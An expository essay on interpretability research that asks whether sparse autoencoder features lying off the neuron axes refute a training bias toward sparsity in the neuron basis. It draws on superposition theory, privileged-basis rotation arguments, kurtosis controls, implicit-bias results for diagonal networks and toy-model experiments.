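# Do sparse autoencoder features that lie off the neuron axes contradict a bias toward sparsity in the neuron basis?

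## What neurons, features and sparse autoencoders are

Artificial neural networks compute with layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs one number. Sparse autoencoders are tools that find patterns in a trained network's internal activity. People can often interpret these patterns, most of which spread over many neurons. But some theory and some experiments suggest that training favours activity concentrated on few neurons. The question is whether the autoencoder results refute that claim, or whether a network that represents more things than it has neurons would produce them even if the claim were true.

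### Three places to read a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which works on one token at a time. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so the vector is a running sum of everything the blocks have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

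The MLP takes two linear steps with a nonlinear one between them. Write x for the vector that the MLP reads from the residual stream, and leave out constant offsets:

h = σ(Ux)

m = Vh

The up-projection matrix U turns x into a longer vector, and the function σ then acts on each entry separately. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero; GELU is a smoother version. The down-projection matrix V brings the result back to the length of the residual stream. Each entry of h belongs to one neuron, and the coordinate direction for that entry is the neuron's axis. Some models use a gated MLP, which has two up-projections and multiplies their results entry by entry, but each entry of h still belongs to one neuron.

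A researcher can therefore record activity at three sites, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by name: the MLP activations h, the MLP output m, and the residual stream. The MLP output has as many entries as the residual stream, and the MLP activations have more. For example, the one-layer transformer that *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied had 512 neurons in its MLP and a residual stream of 128 numbers. Its down-projection therefore sends at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of h to zero, so activity can vary along those dimensions without changing the MLP output.

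### Features and latents

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. One might be that a passage is in French. No definition settles every case. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a network has learned that people have not. They leaned towards the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. It also assumes that features line up with neurons when the network has enough neurons, which is too close to the point in dispute.

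*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature without mentioning neurons, as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Here "feature" means the thing inside the model that represents a property, rather than the property itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes this double use and recommends separating the vehicle (what does the representing) from its content (what is represented).

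A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes it as a learned feature of the autoencoder "rather than a feature of the data". Many papers, including Bricken and colleagues', use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to miss that going from one to the other is an inference. A latent may match a feature, part of one, or nothing in the model. A larger autoencoder often splits one broad latent of a smaller one into several narrow ones, even though the underlying model is the same. So the fact that a latent lies off the neuron axes is not enough to show that a feature does.

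Most work on the question assumes that features correspond to directions. A model's activation vector is then approximately the sum of the directions for the properties it represents, each multiplied by the degree to which that property is present. A neuron is simple to interpret when one feature's direction lies along its axis and no other feature has a component along that axis. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues mention one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

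The usual explanation is superposition, representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them non-orthogonal directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through about the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, which stores the first minus the second, so 1 means only the first is present and −1 means only the second is. The code fails when both are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value stored when neither is present. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens once in ten thousand inputs. When the features are rare, applying a ReLU to the stored number recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and applying a ReLU to its negative does the same for the second. A linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either. Superposition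 therefore depends on features being sparse (rarely present) and on a nonlinear step that can filter out the interference between them.

An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Only n directions are neuron axes, so if a layer has more features than neurons, some features must lie off the axes or share one.

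Features can also lie off the neuron axes without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features that sit on two neuron axes and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but there are still only two feature directions, they are still orthogonal, and rotating them back restores the original code exactly. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to establish that a model uses superposition. Removing superposition also does not guarantee that each neuron responds to only one feature. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, and individual neurons still responded to several features.

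### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train on a large sample of activation vectors from the first. It has to rebuild each vector from a few active latents. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, with x now standing for the recorded activation vector,

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E computes f, which holds one value for each latent. The decoder matrix D has one column for each latent, the latent's decoder vector, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of these columns weighted by the latent values, plus an offset. Both b and c are learned offsets. Training minimises the average over the sample of

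‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latent values and multiplies the total by a chosen constant λ. The penalty drives most latents to exactly zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues also keep every column of D at length 1. Without that constraint training could lower the penalty for free, by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to compensate.

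They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with sizes ranging from 512 latents, the same as the model's number of neurons, to 131,072, and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. Later designs differ. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero, which directly fixes the number of active latents. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe a later setup in which every latent has a learned threshold.

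None of these formulas refers to the neuron axes. If we rotate all the recorded activation vectors and rotate E, D and c to match, every latent keeps its value and the loss stays exactly the same. The objective therefore favours neither decoder vectors on the axes nor those off them. If trained decoder vectors tend to lie on or off the axes, that tendency comes from the activations, or from side effects of the optimiser and the starting weights.

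For an SAE trained on MLP activations, a decoder vector has one entry per neuron, and we can measure how close it lies to an axis in two ways. The first is its cosine with the nearest axis. Because the vector has length 1, its cosine with a neuron's axis is its entry for that neuron, so the cosine with the nearest axis is the size of the largest entry. The second is the number of neurons needed to account for a given share of the vector's weight, such as half. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so we can treat each square as that neuron's share. A vector on an axis has a cosine of 1 and needs one neuron, while a vector with four entries of 0.5 has a cosine of 0.5 and needs four neurons to account for all of its weight.

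A random direction over 512 neurons has a typical entry of about 0.04 and a largest entry of about 0.14. Its ten largest entries carry roughly 14% of the weight, and its largest sixty or so carry half. Most people would say that a decoder vector whose largest entry is 0.4 lies well off every axis, but it is still much closer to one than a random direction typically is.

The measurement uses decoder vectors because they are the autoencoder's estimate of what each feature adds to the activations. The encoder has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from its neighbours, and the best direction for detection may differ from the feature's own direction. In a comment that appears with the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, reported a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights.

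### What a rotation does at each site

Whether a direction lies on an axis matters only where the network has a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from their rotations. The architecture does not privilege a basis at a given site if one can rotate the activations there and restore the original function with a matching change to the neighbouring weights.

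Rotating the inputs to the MLP's ReLU neurons changes the result, even if the rotation is undone after the ReLU. Suppose two neurons have inputs, or pre-activations, of (1, −1). Without a rotation, ReLU returns (1, 0). If the inputs are first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, they become (0, −1.41), and ReLU returns (0, 0). Rotating back leaves (0, 0) unchanged, so the information that the first neuron had a positive input is lost. If the inputs are rotated counterclockwise by 45 degrees instead, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

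Relabelling the neurons, by contrast, doesn't change the layer's output. If we swap the two neurons before ReLU and swap them back afterwards, we get (1, 0) again. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the parts of a transformer by which changes of this kind leave its function intact. An MLP with GELU allows only permutations of its neurons. With ReLU, a neuron can also be split into several scaled copies that add up to the original. Neither operation mixes different neurons, so the neuron axes keep their special status.

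A privileged basis makes it possible for features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues describe such a basis as an incentive for features to align, and as the minimum condition for asking whether they do. They hold that superposition pushes features away from alignment.

The same test gives a different result in the residual stream, where changing the weights can compensate for a rotation. If R is a rotation with inverse Rᵀ, we can replace the stream vector x by Rx, the up-projection U by URᵀ, and the down-projection V by RV. The input to the nonlinearity is then URᵀRx, which equals Ux, as before. The MLP writes RVσ(Ux), which is its old output rotated by R, and adding this to Rx gives the old sum rotated by R. If we adjust the attention weights, initial embedding and final readout in the same way, the whole model computes the same function as before. Ashkboos,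 Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this as a theorem in *SliceGPT* and use it to compress language models.

This operation can change every coordinate of the residual stream, but it leaves every MLP activation unchanged. It can also change every coordinate of the MLP output, because no nonlinearity acts on those entries individually before they are added to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suspect that this is why MLP activations work better than MLP outputs for neuron-by-neuron analysis.

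Normalisation layers, which rescale the stream before each block reads it, complicate this slightly. Plain RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which a rotation doesn't change because it depends only on the vector's length. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of all coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Both usually also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale. Ashkboos and colleagues remove these dependences on the choice of coordinates, without changing the model's output, by folding the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream and the scales into the matrices that read from it.

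Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, carried out the rotation on a transformer they had trained with an RMSNorm that had a single scale for all coordinates. They multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The architecture therefore gives the coordinates of the residual stream no special role. Training might still give them one, because Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

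### Kurtosis and the rotation control

A neuron-basis sparsity bias is a tendency of training to produce representations that are sparser along the neuron axes than along rotated axes. Such a bias can take stronger and weaker forms. Testing for it requires a measure of sparsity and a set of rotated axes to compare with.

Kurtosis is a common measure of how far a few large values dominate a set. It is the average fourth power of the values' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their average squared deviation. A Gaussian distribution, the ordinary bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. If one neuron out of 100 has an activation of 10 on some token and the other 99 have activations of 0, the mean is 0.1, the average squared deviation is 0.99, the average fourth power of the deviations is about 96, and the kurtosis is about 98.

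The rotation control repeats a measurement after randomly rotating the axes of the recorded activity, without changing the network. In the example, rotation preserves the vector's length of 10 and its distances from the other vectors, which are rotated with it. But its 100 coordinates now look like draws from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1, and their kurtosis falls from 98 to about 3. This fall is due entirely to the change of axes. If the activity had been spread over the neurons like Gaussian noise to begin with, the kurtosis would have been near 3 both before and after the rotation.

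The number 3 comes from an argument by Elhage and colleagues in the residual stream study. If no axis is special, each feature has a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a large space behave like independent Gaussian draws. An activation vector is a sum of such directions, so its coordinates are also Gaussian, which gives a kurtosis of 3. A kurtosis above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, but a privileged basis could still produce a kurtosis of 3 if the features on its axes took Gaussian values.

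In the MLP activations, ReLU sets every negative input to zero, whether or not the network has been trained. If the pre-activations are Gaussian around zero, as they roughly are in a wide network with random weights, the values after ReLU have a kurtosis of about 5.4, and a random rotation lowers it to about 3. An untrained layer therefore passes the test for special axes. To attribute sparsity to training, one has to show that the trained layer is sparser than ReLU alone would make it.

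Kurtosis can also be computed over the entries of a single decoder vector, where it can be high even if the vector is spread over many neurons. For example, a decoder vector over 512 neurons might have one entry of 0.4 and the rest about 0.04 in size, half of them positive and half negative. The top neuron carries only 16% of the squared weight, so the vector is spread out on any reasonable count, yet its kurtosis is about 14. Nanda's replication found a similar pattern. One neuron explained 4% of the latents well, two to ten neurons explained another 4%, and the remaining 92% were dense in the neuron basis, but kurtosis still showed that basis to be privileged.

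## What a bias toward neurons predicts when features outnumber them

The claim that training favours neurons can mean at least three things, and it matters which one a critic has in mind.

The strong claim is that every feature a network represents has its own neuron. A single well-established feature off the neuron axes would refute it, and so would a layer that represents more features than it has neurons. An off-axis latent would refute it only if the latent matched a feature.

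The conditional claim is that each feature gets its own neuron as long as there are neurons to spare. Features that lie off the axes would refute it only in a layer with fewer features than neurons, because the claim doesn't cover layers with more. Nobody knows how many features a trained language model has, so the cleanest tests use small networks whose features the researcher chose.

The neuron-basis sparsity bias defined earlier is a comparative claim that representations are sparser along the neuron axes than along rotated ones. It does not imply that any individual feature lies along a neuron axis. A rotation control would refute it if the rotated axes were just as sparse. In MLP activations, ReLU alone makes the neuron axes sparser than rotated ones, so the trained layer must also show a larger difference than an untrained one.

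The strong claim entails the conditional one, but the comparative claim can hold when both are false, because it only requires the neuron axes to do better than a random rotation. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the original axes of each of 12 language models with random rotations and with the best rotation they could find. The original axes matched linguistic properties better than random ones did, but much less well than the best rotation. The researchers also point out that an axis can carry more information about some property than a random direction does and still respond to several unrelated things.

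### Why an elementwise nonlinearity could fix the neurons

The most direct reason to expect neurons to matter is that the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) use this to prove a theorem about pairs of networks that solve the same task. They are interested in comparing artificial networks with brains, where researchers disagree about whether to match whole populations of neurons or single ones.

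They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant offset) that loses no information converts the pre-activations of one into those of the other. The networks are strongly aligned if each neuron's pre-activation in one is a multiple of a single neuron's pre-activation in the other. A rotation is a linear map, so two networks whose pre-activations differ by a 45-degree rotation are weakly aligned at that layer but usually not strongly aligned.

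The theorem is that weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment of the neurons the task uses. A ReLU neuron counts as used if its pre-activation crosses zero somewhere on the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output a nonzero weight.

The proof for ReLU compares where the two networks, A and B, have kinks, meaning abrupt changes in slope. A ReLU neuron's output is flat while its pre-activation is below zero and rises once it is above, so the next layer's values have a kink where the pre-activation crosses zero. Because B's pre-activations are an affine function of A's, the kinks of both networks can be drawn in the same space. If the next layers are also weakly aligned, an affine map carries A's values there to B's. An affine map that loses no information can't smooth out a kink, so B must have a kink wherever A has one. But B has kinks only where one of its own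 neurons has a pre-activation of zero. For each used neuron in A, B must therefore have a neuron whose pre-activation is zero in exactly the same places, and two affine functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other. Networks that differ by a 45-degree rotation have their kinks along different lines, so they generally fail to match one layer later.

How many neurons have to match depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose a layer has d neurons, and a network of that architecture must use at least m of them to reach a given loss. Yamins and Nayebi show that at least a fraction m/d of the layer's neurons then have counterparts in the other network. If a task needs at least 384 of a layer's 512 neurons, for example, at least 75% of the 512 match. They argue that the fraction is often not tiny in practice, since larger models keep getting better at prediction, but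 they haven't measured it. They suggest estimating it by pruning neurons or by retraining with narrower layers.

The theorem assumes that the two networks are already weakly aligned at both layers. A second theorem is meant to justify that assumption. If two networks match at their final layer and contain no redundant neurons, their earlier layers also match, except for a set of weight settings that has probability zero under a uniform draw. Training does not draw weights uniformly, as Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge, so it could in principle favour the exceptions, but they see no particular reason to think that it does. They prove their results for ReLU and for softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, and expect the main ideas to carry over to GELU.

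In a transformer, the argument covers the MLP activations and, in a modified form, the attention heads. It doesn't cover the residual stream, where Yamins and Nayebi find only weak alignment, which agrees with the rotation argument. As de Varda and colleagues note, the theory therefore doesn't predict the modest preference for the original axes that they found in the residual stream. They suggest that Adam, a coordinate-wise optimiser, may be one source of this preference.

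The restriction to hard tasks and networks without redundancy is essential, because a network's function does not by itself determine what its individual neurons do. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) cites an analysis of linear networks in which two networks that compute the same function can have entirely unrelated internal representations. Linear networks have no kinks to constrain what each neuron does. The paper then examines what further conditions, based on optimality, would force every network that implements a function to have the same single-neuron responses.

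Even where the theorem by Yamins and Nayebi applies, it concerns only whether neurons recur across networks, and a neuron can recur without being sparse or devoted to one feature. Suppose x and y are two features and the task requires |x + y|. Two ReLU neurons can compute it as ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y). Any network that computes it this way has kinks where x + y = 0, so its neurons match those of every other such network. Yet each neuron responds to both x and y. (One could reply that x + y is the real feature here, which again raises the difficulty of defining features.) Having more features than neurons may even strengthen the match. A layer in that situation has few spare neurons, so m/d should be high, and by the theorem, independently trained networks would then converge on the same polysemantic neurons.

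### Sparsity from gradient descent

Another body of theory starts from the training algorithm. When a model has more parameters than training examples, many settings of its weights fit the data perfectly, and the starting weights and gradient descent determine which one training reaches. Researchers call the resulting preference for some settings over others an implicit bias, because no term in the loss imposes it.

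The standard example of an implicit bias toward sparsity is the diagonal linear network, which Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed in detail. The model computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but each weight is the difference of two squares:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

Training adjusts u and v. One can view the model as a two-layer network in which each hidden unit connects to only one input, which is why it is called "diagonal". The model can express any weighted sum of the inputs, exactly as ordinary linear regression can, and differs only in the path training takes.

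Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ. In the limit of very small steps, gradient descent gives

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ

dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ

Each parameter changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. If every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at the same small value α, then at any later time

wᵢ = α²(e^{4sᵢ} − e^{−4sᵢ})

where sᵢ is the total of −gᵢ accumulated so far. Every weight starts at zero, and a weight that receives a somewhat stronger push ends up very much larger than its neighbours.

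With one training example that has inputs (2, 1) and target 2, any weights satisfying 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit perfectly. The first input is twice the second, so s₁ is always twice s₂, and the growth factor e^{4s₁} is the square of e^{4s₂}. With α = 0.01, the first weight must grow by a factor of about 10,000 to get from α² = 0.0001 to roughly 1. By then the second weight has grown by a factor of only 100, to about 0.01. Training ends near (0.995, 0.01), close to (1, 0), the solution with the smallest L1 norm (sum of absolute values). With α = 0.1, it ends near (0.95, 0.10). With α = 10, the growth factors stay close to 1, both weights move almost linearly, and training ends near (0.8, 0.4), the solution with the smallest L2 norm (ordinary length).

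Woodworth and colleagues prove this in general. If training from a uniform starting value α fits the data perfectly, it reaches the solution that minimises

α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

Near zero, q behaves like z², and for large z it grows like |z| log|z|, only slightly faster than |z|. A large α therefore gives the minimum-L2 solution, while a small α approaches the minimum-L1 solution. If the target depends on only r of d inputs, the minimum-L1 solution can generalise from on the order of r log d examples, while the minimum-L2 solution needs on the order of d. The sparse limit can be hard to reach, however. The bound for getting close to the L1 solution requires an exponentially small α, and experiments in the true limit may be computationally infeasible.

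*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to deeper diagonal networks and describes how the weights grow. When the weights start tiny, they become large one at a time. Each weight's waiting time is a distance divided by a speed. The distance depends on the weight's starting parameters, and the speed depends on how strongly its input correlates with the remaining error. As the starting values shrink, waiting takes up nearly all of the training time. The final solution minimises a weighted L1 norm, with a separate coefficient for each coordinate and each sign.

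Those weights can decide which coordinates training uses. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) notes that if the starting values do not go to zero uniformly, the sparsity pattern can differ vastly from that of the plain L1 solution. In the example above, if u₁ and v₁ start at 0.00001 while u₂ and v₂ start at 0.01, training ends near (0.04, 1.93). The solution is still sparse, but it relies mainly on the second input instead of the first.

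The diagonal structure is the main obstacle to applying this to neurons. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, gives the corresponding result for fully connected two-layer linear networks. When these networks start from infinitesimally small weights, they reach the solution with the smallest L2 norm, which in the example is (0.8, 0.4). Rotating the coordinate system doesn't change the L2 norm, so it can't favour any axes. Sparsity in the given coordinates therefore comes from an architecture that ties each parameter to one coordinate, and gradient descent alone doesn't produce it.

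The theorems on diagonal networks show that gradient descent can produce coordinate sparsity without a penalty. They don't cover a transformer's MLP, which has full matrices on both sides of its neurons, so only the nonlinearity singles the neurons out. Zhao and colleagues cite work that found similar stepwise growth in ReLU networks started from small weights, which gives some support to the analogy between diagonal networks and MLPs. But the analogy is more informative about which units a network ends up using than about what each unit represents.

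### Using few neurons, sparse activity and one feature per neuron

In a diagonal network, an L1-like solution leaves most weights near zero on every input, so the trained model as a whole depends on only a few hidden units. This sparsity doesn't limit how many features share each remaining unit, and a preference for few units can increase the sharing. If a layer has to represent 40 features and training leaves only 10 of its neurons in use, at least 30 of the features cannot have a neuron to themselves, even if the layer has hundreds of idle neurons.

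A vector, such as the activations on one token or the direction of one feature, is sparse in the neuron basis if it has only a few large entries. Different vectors can have their large entries in different places, so a layer can use all of its neurons even when each vector is sparse.

In a hypothetical layer with 512 neurons and 4,096 features, each feature raises two neurons by the same amount, and the pairs are spread evenly, so every neuron responds to 16 features. If five features that share no neurons are present on a token, 10 neurons are active and 502 are silent. The kurtosis across neurons is about 49, and a random rotation lowers it to about 3. The layer easily passes a test of the comparative claim, even though no neuron responds to only one feature.

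High kurtosis is therefore not evidence that each neuron represents one feature, and polysemantic neurons are not evidence against sparsity in the neuron basis. The two theoretical arguments for a bias toward neurons do not predict one feature per neuron either. One predicts that neurons recur across networks, and the other predicts that training may leave many units unused.

### What counting rules out

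The numbers in that example match the autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely, which had 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Suppose the layer does represent 4,096 features. At most 512 of them, or 12.5%, can each have a neuron that no other feature uses, however strongly training favours neurons.

Fewer than 12.5% of the features can have their own neuron if the network represents the remaining features in the same layer, because dedicating every neuron to a single feature would leave none for the rest. If 256 neurons each serve one feature, the other 3,840 features have to share the other 256 neurons. If each of those features uses one neuron, each shared neuron carries an average of 15 features, compared with 8 if all 512 neurons were shared equally.

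When a layer has more features than neurons, the strong claim fails because there aren't enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The conditional claim applies only when there are neurons to spare, so it can still be true here. Off-axis features in such a layer are therefore not evidence that training has no preference for neurons.

Crowding alone doesn't explain features that spread over most of the layer, because every feature in a crowded layer could still be very sparse over neurons. There are 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 ways to choose two neurons out of 512, so 4,096 features could each have a different pair and use only about 3% of the pairs. With three neurons per feature, there are more than 22 million combinations.

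Sparse codes can cause strong interference between two features, but this may be rare. If each feature has two equal positive entries, two features that share one neuron have a cosine of 0.5. However, two randomly chosen pairs of neurons have only about a 0.8% chance of sharing exactly one neuron, and otherwise the cosine is almost always zero.

We can compare this with codes that spread each feature more widely. Let each feature occupy k randomly chosen neurons, with entries of equal size and random sign. To have length 1, a direction needs entries of ±1/√k. Two such features share k²/512 neurons on average. Each shared neuron contributes +1/k or −1/k to the cosine, and because the signs are random, the average squared cosine is the number of shared neurons times 1/k²:

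(k²/512) × (1/k²) = 1/512

The k cancels, so the root-mean-square cosine is 1/√512, or about 0.044, whether each feature occupies two neurons or all 512. The sparse code has a few large overlaps and the spread-out code has many small ones, but the average square is the same.

No arrangement has much less total overlap than random-sign codes. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound for d directions of length 1 in n dimensions: the squared cosines, summed over all ordered pairs of different directions, total at least d(d − n)/n. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, this gives a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.041, so random-sign codes are within about 7% of the minimum for every k. A code that puts eight features on each neuron, all pointing the same way, reaches the minimum exactly but is useless because no readout can separate the eight. Total overlap is therefore a poor measure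 of a code's quality.

More generally, overlaps alone can't explain spread-out features. Rotating all 4,096 directions together leaves every cosine unchanged, yet it can turn a code with two neurons per feature into one that uses all 512 for each feature. Any preference between the two has to come from something that a rotation changes, such as the nonlinearity, a restriction on signs or the way training updates the weights. A readout that works with small interference but not large may favour spreading features out to some extent, but it would work equally well with a rotated version of whatever code it favours.

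A small calculation gives a rough idea of how much such a readout would benefit from spreading features across more neurons. Suppose 20 of the 4,096 features are present at strength 1, and a readout for an absent feature makes a mistake whenever interference reaches half the strength of a real signal. With random signs, the error rate is about 7% if each feature occupies two neurons, about 1.5% with eight neurons, and about 0.6% with all 512. Most of the improvement comes from going from two neurons to eight.

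If all the entries are positive, however, a small k (the number of neurons per feature) works better, because overlaps add up instead of cancelling. The average cosine is then k/512, which is 0.004 for two neurons, about 0.1 for 50 and 0.5 for 256. With 20 features present, the readout for an absent one picks up an average of 0.08 in the two-neuron code and almost 2 in the 50-neuron code, or nearly twice the strength of a real signal. Subtracting a constant offset can remove this average, but only if the number of features present is fairly steady.

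Although MLP activations after ReLU are never negative, this second calculation may not apply, because a feature can lower a neuron that other features have raised, which gives its direction a negative entry. Real codes could fall anywhere between the two cases. Features that outnumber neurons can't each have their own neuron, but this doesn't determine whether a feature should occupy two neurons or most of the layer. If most features turn out to spread over a large part of a layer, crowding explains this only partly at best, and a defender of a bias toward neurons still has to explain the rest.

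### The number of latents is not the number of features

All of this arithmetic uses 4,096 as the number of features, but that is the number of latents Bricken and colleagues chose. Their autoencoders for that one layer ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, so we cannot infer from an autoencoder's width that features outnumber neurons.

Wider autoencoders usually reconstruct the activations more accurately, but this is only weak evidence that they find features narrower ones missed, because splitting broad features into finer pieces would also improve reconstruction.

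The autoencoder's width also affects alignment statistics. With 512 axes, at most 12.5% of 4,096 latents can each have an axis to themselves, and at most 0.4% of 131,072 latents can. Training a wider autoencoder can therefore push this share toward zero without any change in the model. Splitting can also inflate measured alignment. If the autoencoder splits one feature on a neuron axis into ten latents that all stay close to that axis, counting latents near an axis gives ten aligned features instead of one.

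Features may well outnumber neurons in a layer of 512 neurons that helps predict text on every subject, but the evidence has to come from something other than the size of the dictionary. Small models in which the researcher planted a known number of features avoid this problem.

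## Small trained models in which the true features are known

When researchers build the features into the training data, they can see from the trained weights which neurons each feature uses, without needing an autoencoder.

### Storing features in a linear hidden layer

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of feature values through a layer with fewer dimensions than features and rebuild the list on the other side. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability S. Otherwise it takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The basic model is

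h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list of feature values, h is the hidden layer, and column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in that layer. The output uses the same matrix, transposed, to read the features back. Training minimises the average of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error on feature i.

One series of runs used 20 features and about 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the model gave each of the most important features its own orthogonal direction and ignored the rest. A version without the output ReLU did this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the model represented more features as they became rarer. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, initially in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. A model with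 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

In the smallest case, two equally important features in one dimension, we can work out by hand when sharing the dimension gives a lower loss. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. If the model stores only the first feature, its best output for the second is that feature's average value, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. If it stores the first minus the second, it makes errors only when both are present, and the loss is p²/3. Sharing therefore gives a lower loss whenever p is below 4/7. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much as errors on the first, p must be below 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found that the switch from one code to the other was abrupt.

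Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove how much overlap between feature directions can reduce the loss when there are many features. To make the problem tractable, they give all features equal importance, let feature values be positive or negative, and replace the output ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. If each feature is present with probability p and the model has d hidden dimensions, it can reduce the loss by an amount of order pd without overlap. With overlap and the power k, the reduction is of order pd^k if there are more than d^k features and p is below about 1/d^k. For cubes and 10 dimensions, overlap thus improves the reduction about a hundredfold, leaving aside constant factors, if there are more than 1,000 features and each is present on fewer than one input in a thousand. For feature values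 with a roughly Gaussian distribution, the reduction can't exceed order d at any sparsity, so overlap gains at most a constant factor when features are common. Between these extremes, the upper and lower bounds differ, and their simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions don't establish how large the reduction is.

The stored features form regular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with the groups orthogonal to one another. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proves that features in this toy model separate into such groups once they use up the layer's capacity. In its example of five features in three dimensions, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane.

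The basic model demonstrates that trained networks can use superposition, but it can't test whether they favour the neuron basis, because its hidden layer, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, which doesn't change when the hidden layer is rotated. The loss would be the same whether the line for heads and tails lay along one hidden coordinate or ran diagonally across all three. The quantities that Ivanov and colleagues use to classify the shapes don't change under rotation either.

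### Adding a nonlinearity to the hidden layer

To get a privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer as well:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A small example shows why this favours the neuron axes. In a model with two features, two neurons and no offset b, both features are rebuilt perfectly if each has its own neuron. If the directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first feature becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the second (−0.71, 0.71). The model still rebuilds the first correctly when it is present alone. But when the second is present alone, the hidden ReLU removes its negative entry and leaves (0, 0.71), so the model outputs 0.5 for both features instead of 0 and 1. Directions without negative entries avoid this error, but two such directions can be orthogonal only if they use different neurons.

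The main experiment had 10 features and 5 neurons, and each feature was 0.75 times as important as the one before. At each level of sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, neurons represented a few features each and then gradually more, and some models contained both single-feature and multi-feature neurons. Even when features shared neurons, the solutions were still organised by neuron, since each feature typically corresponded to a particular set of neurons.

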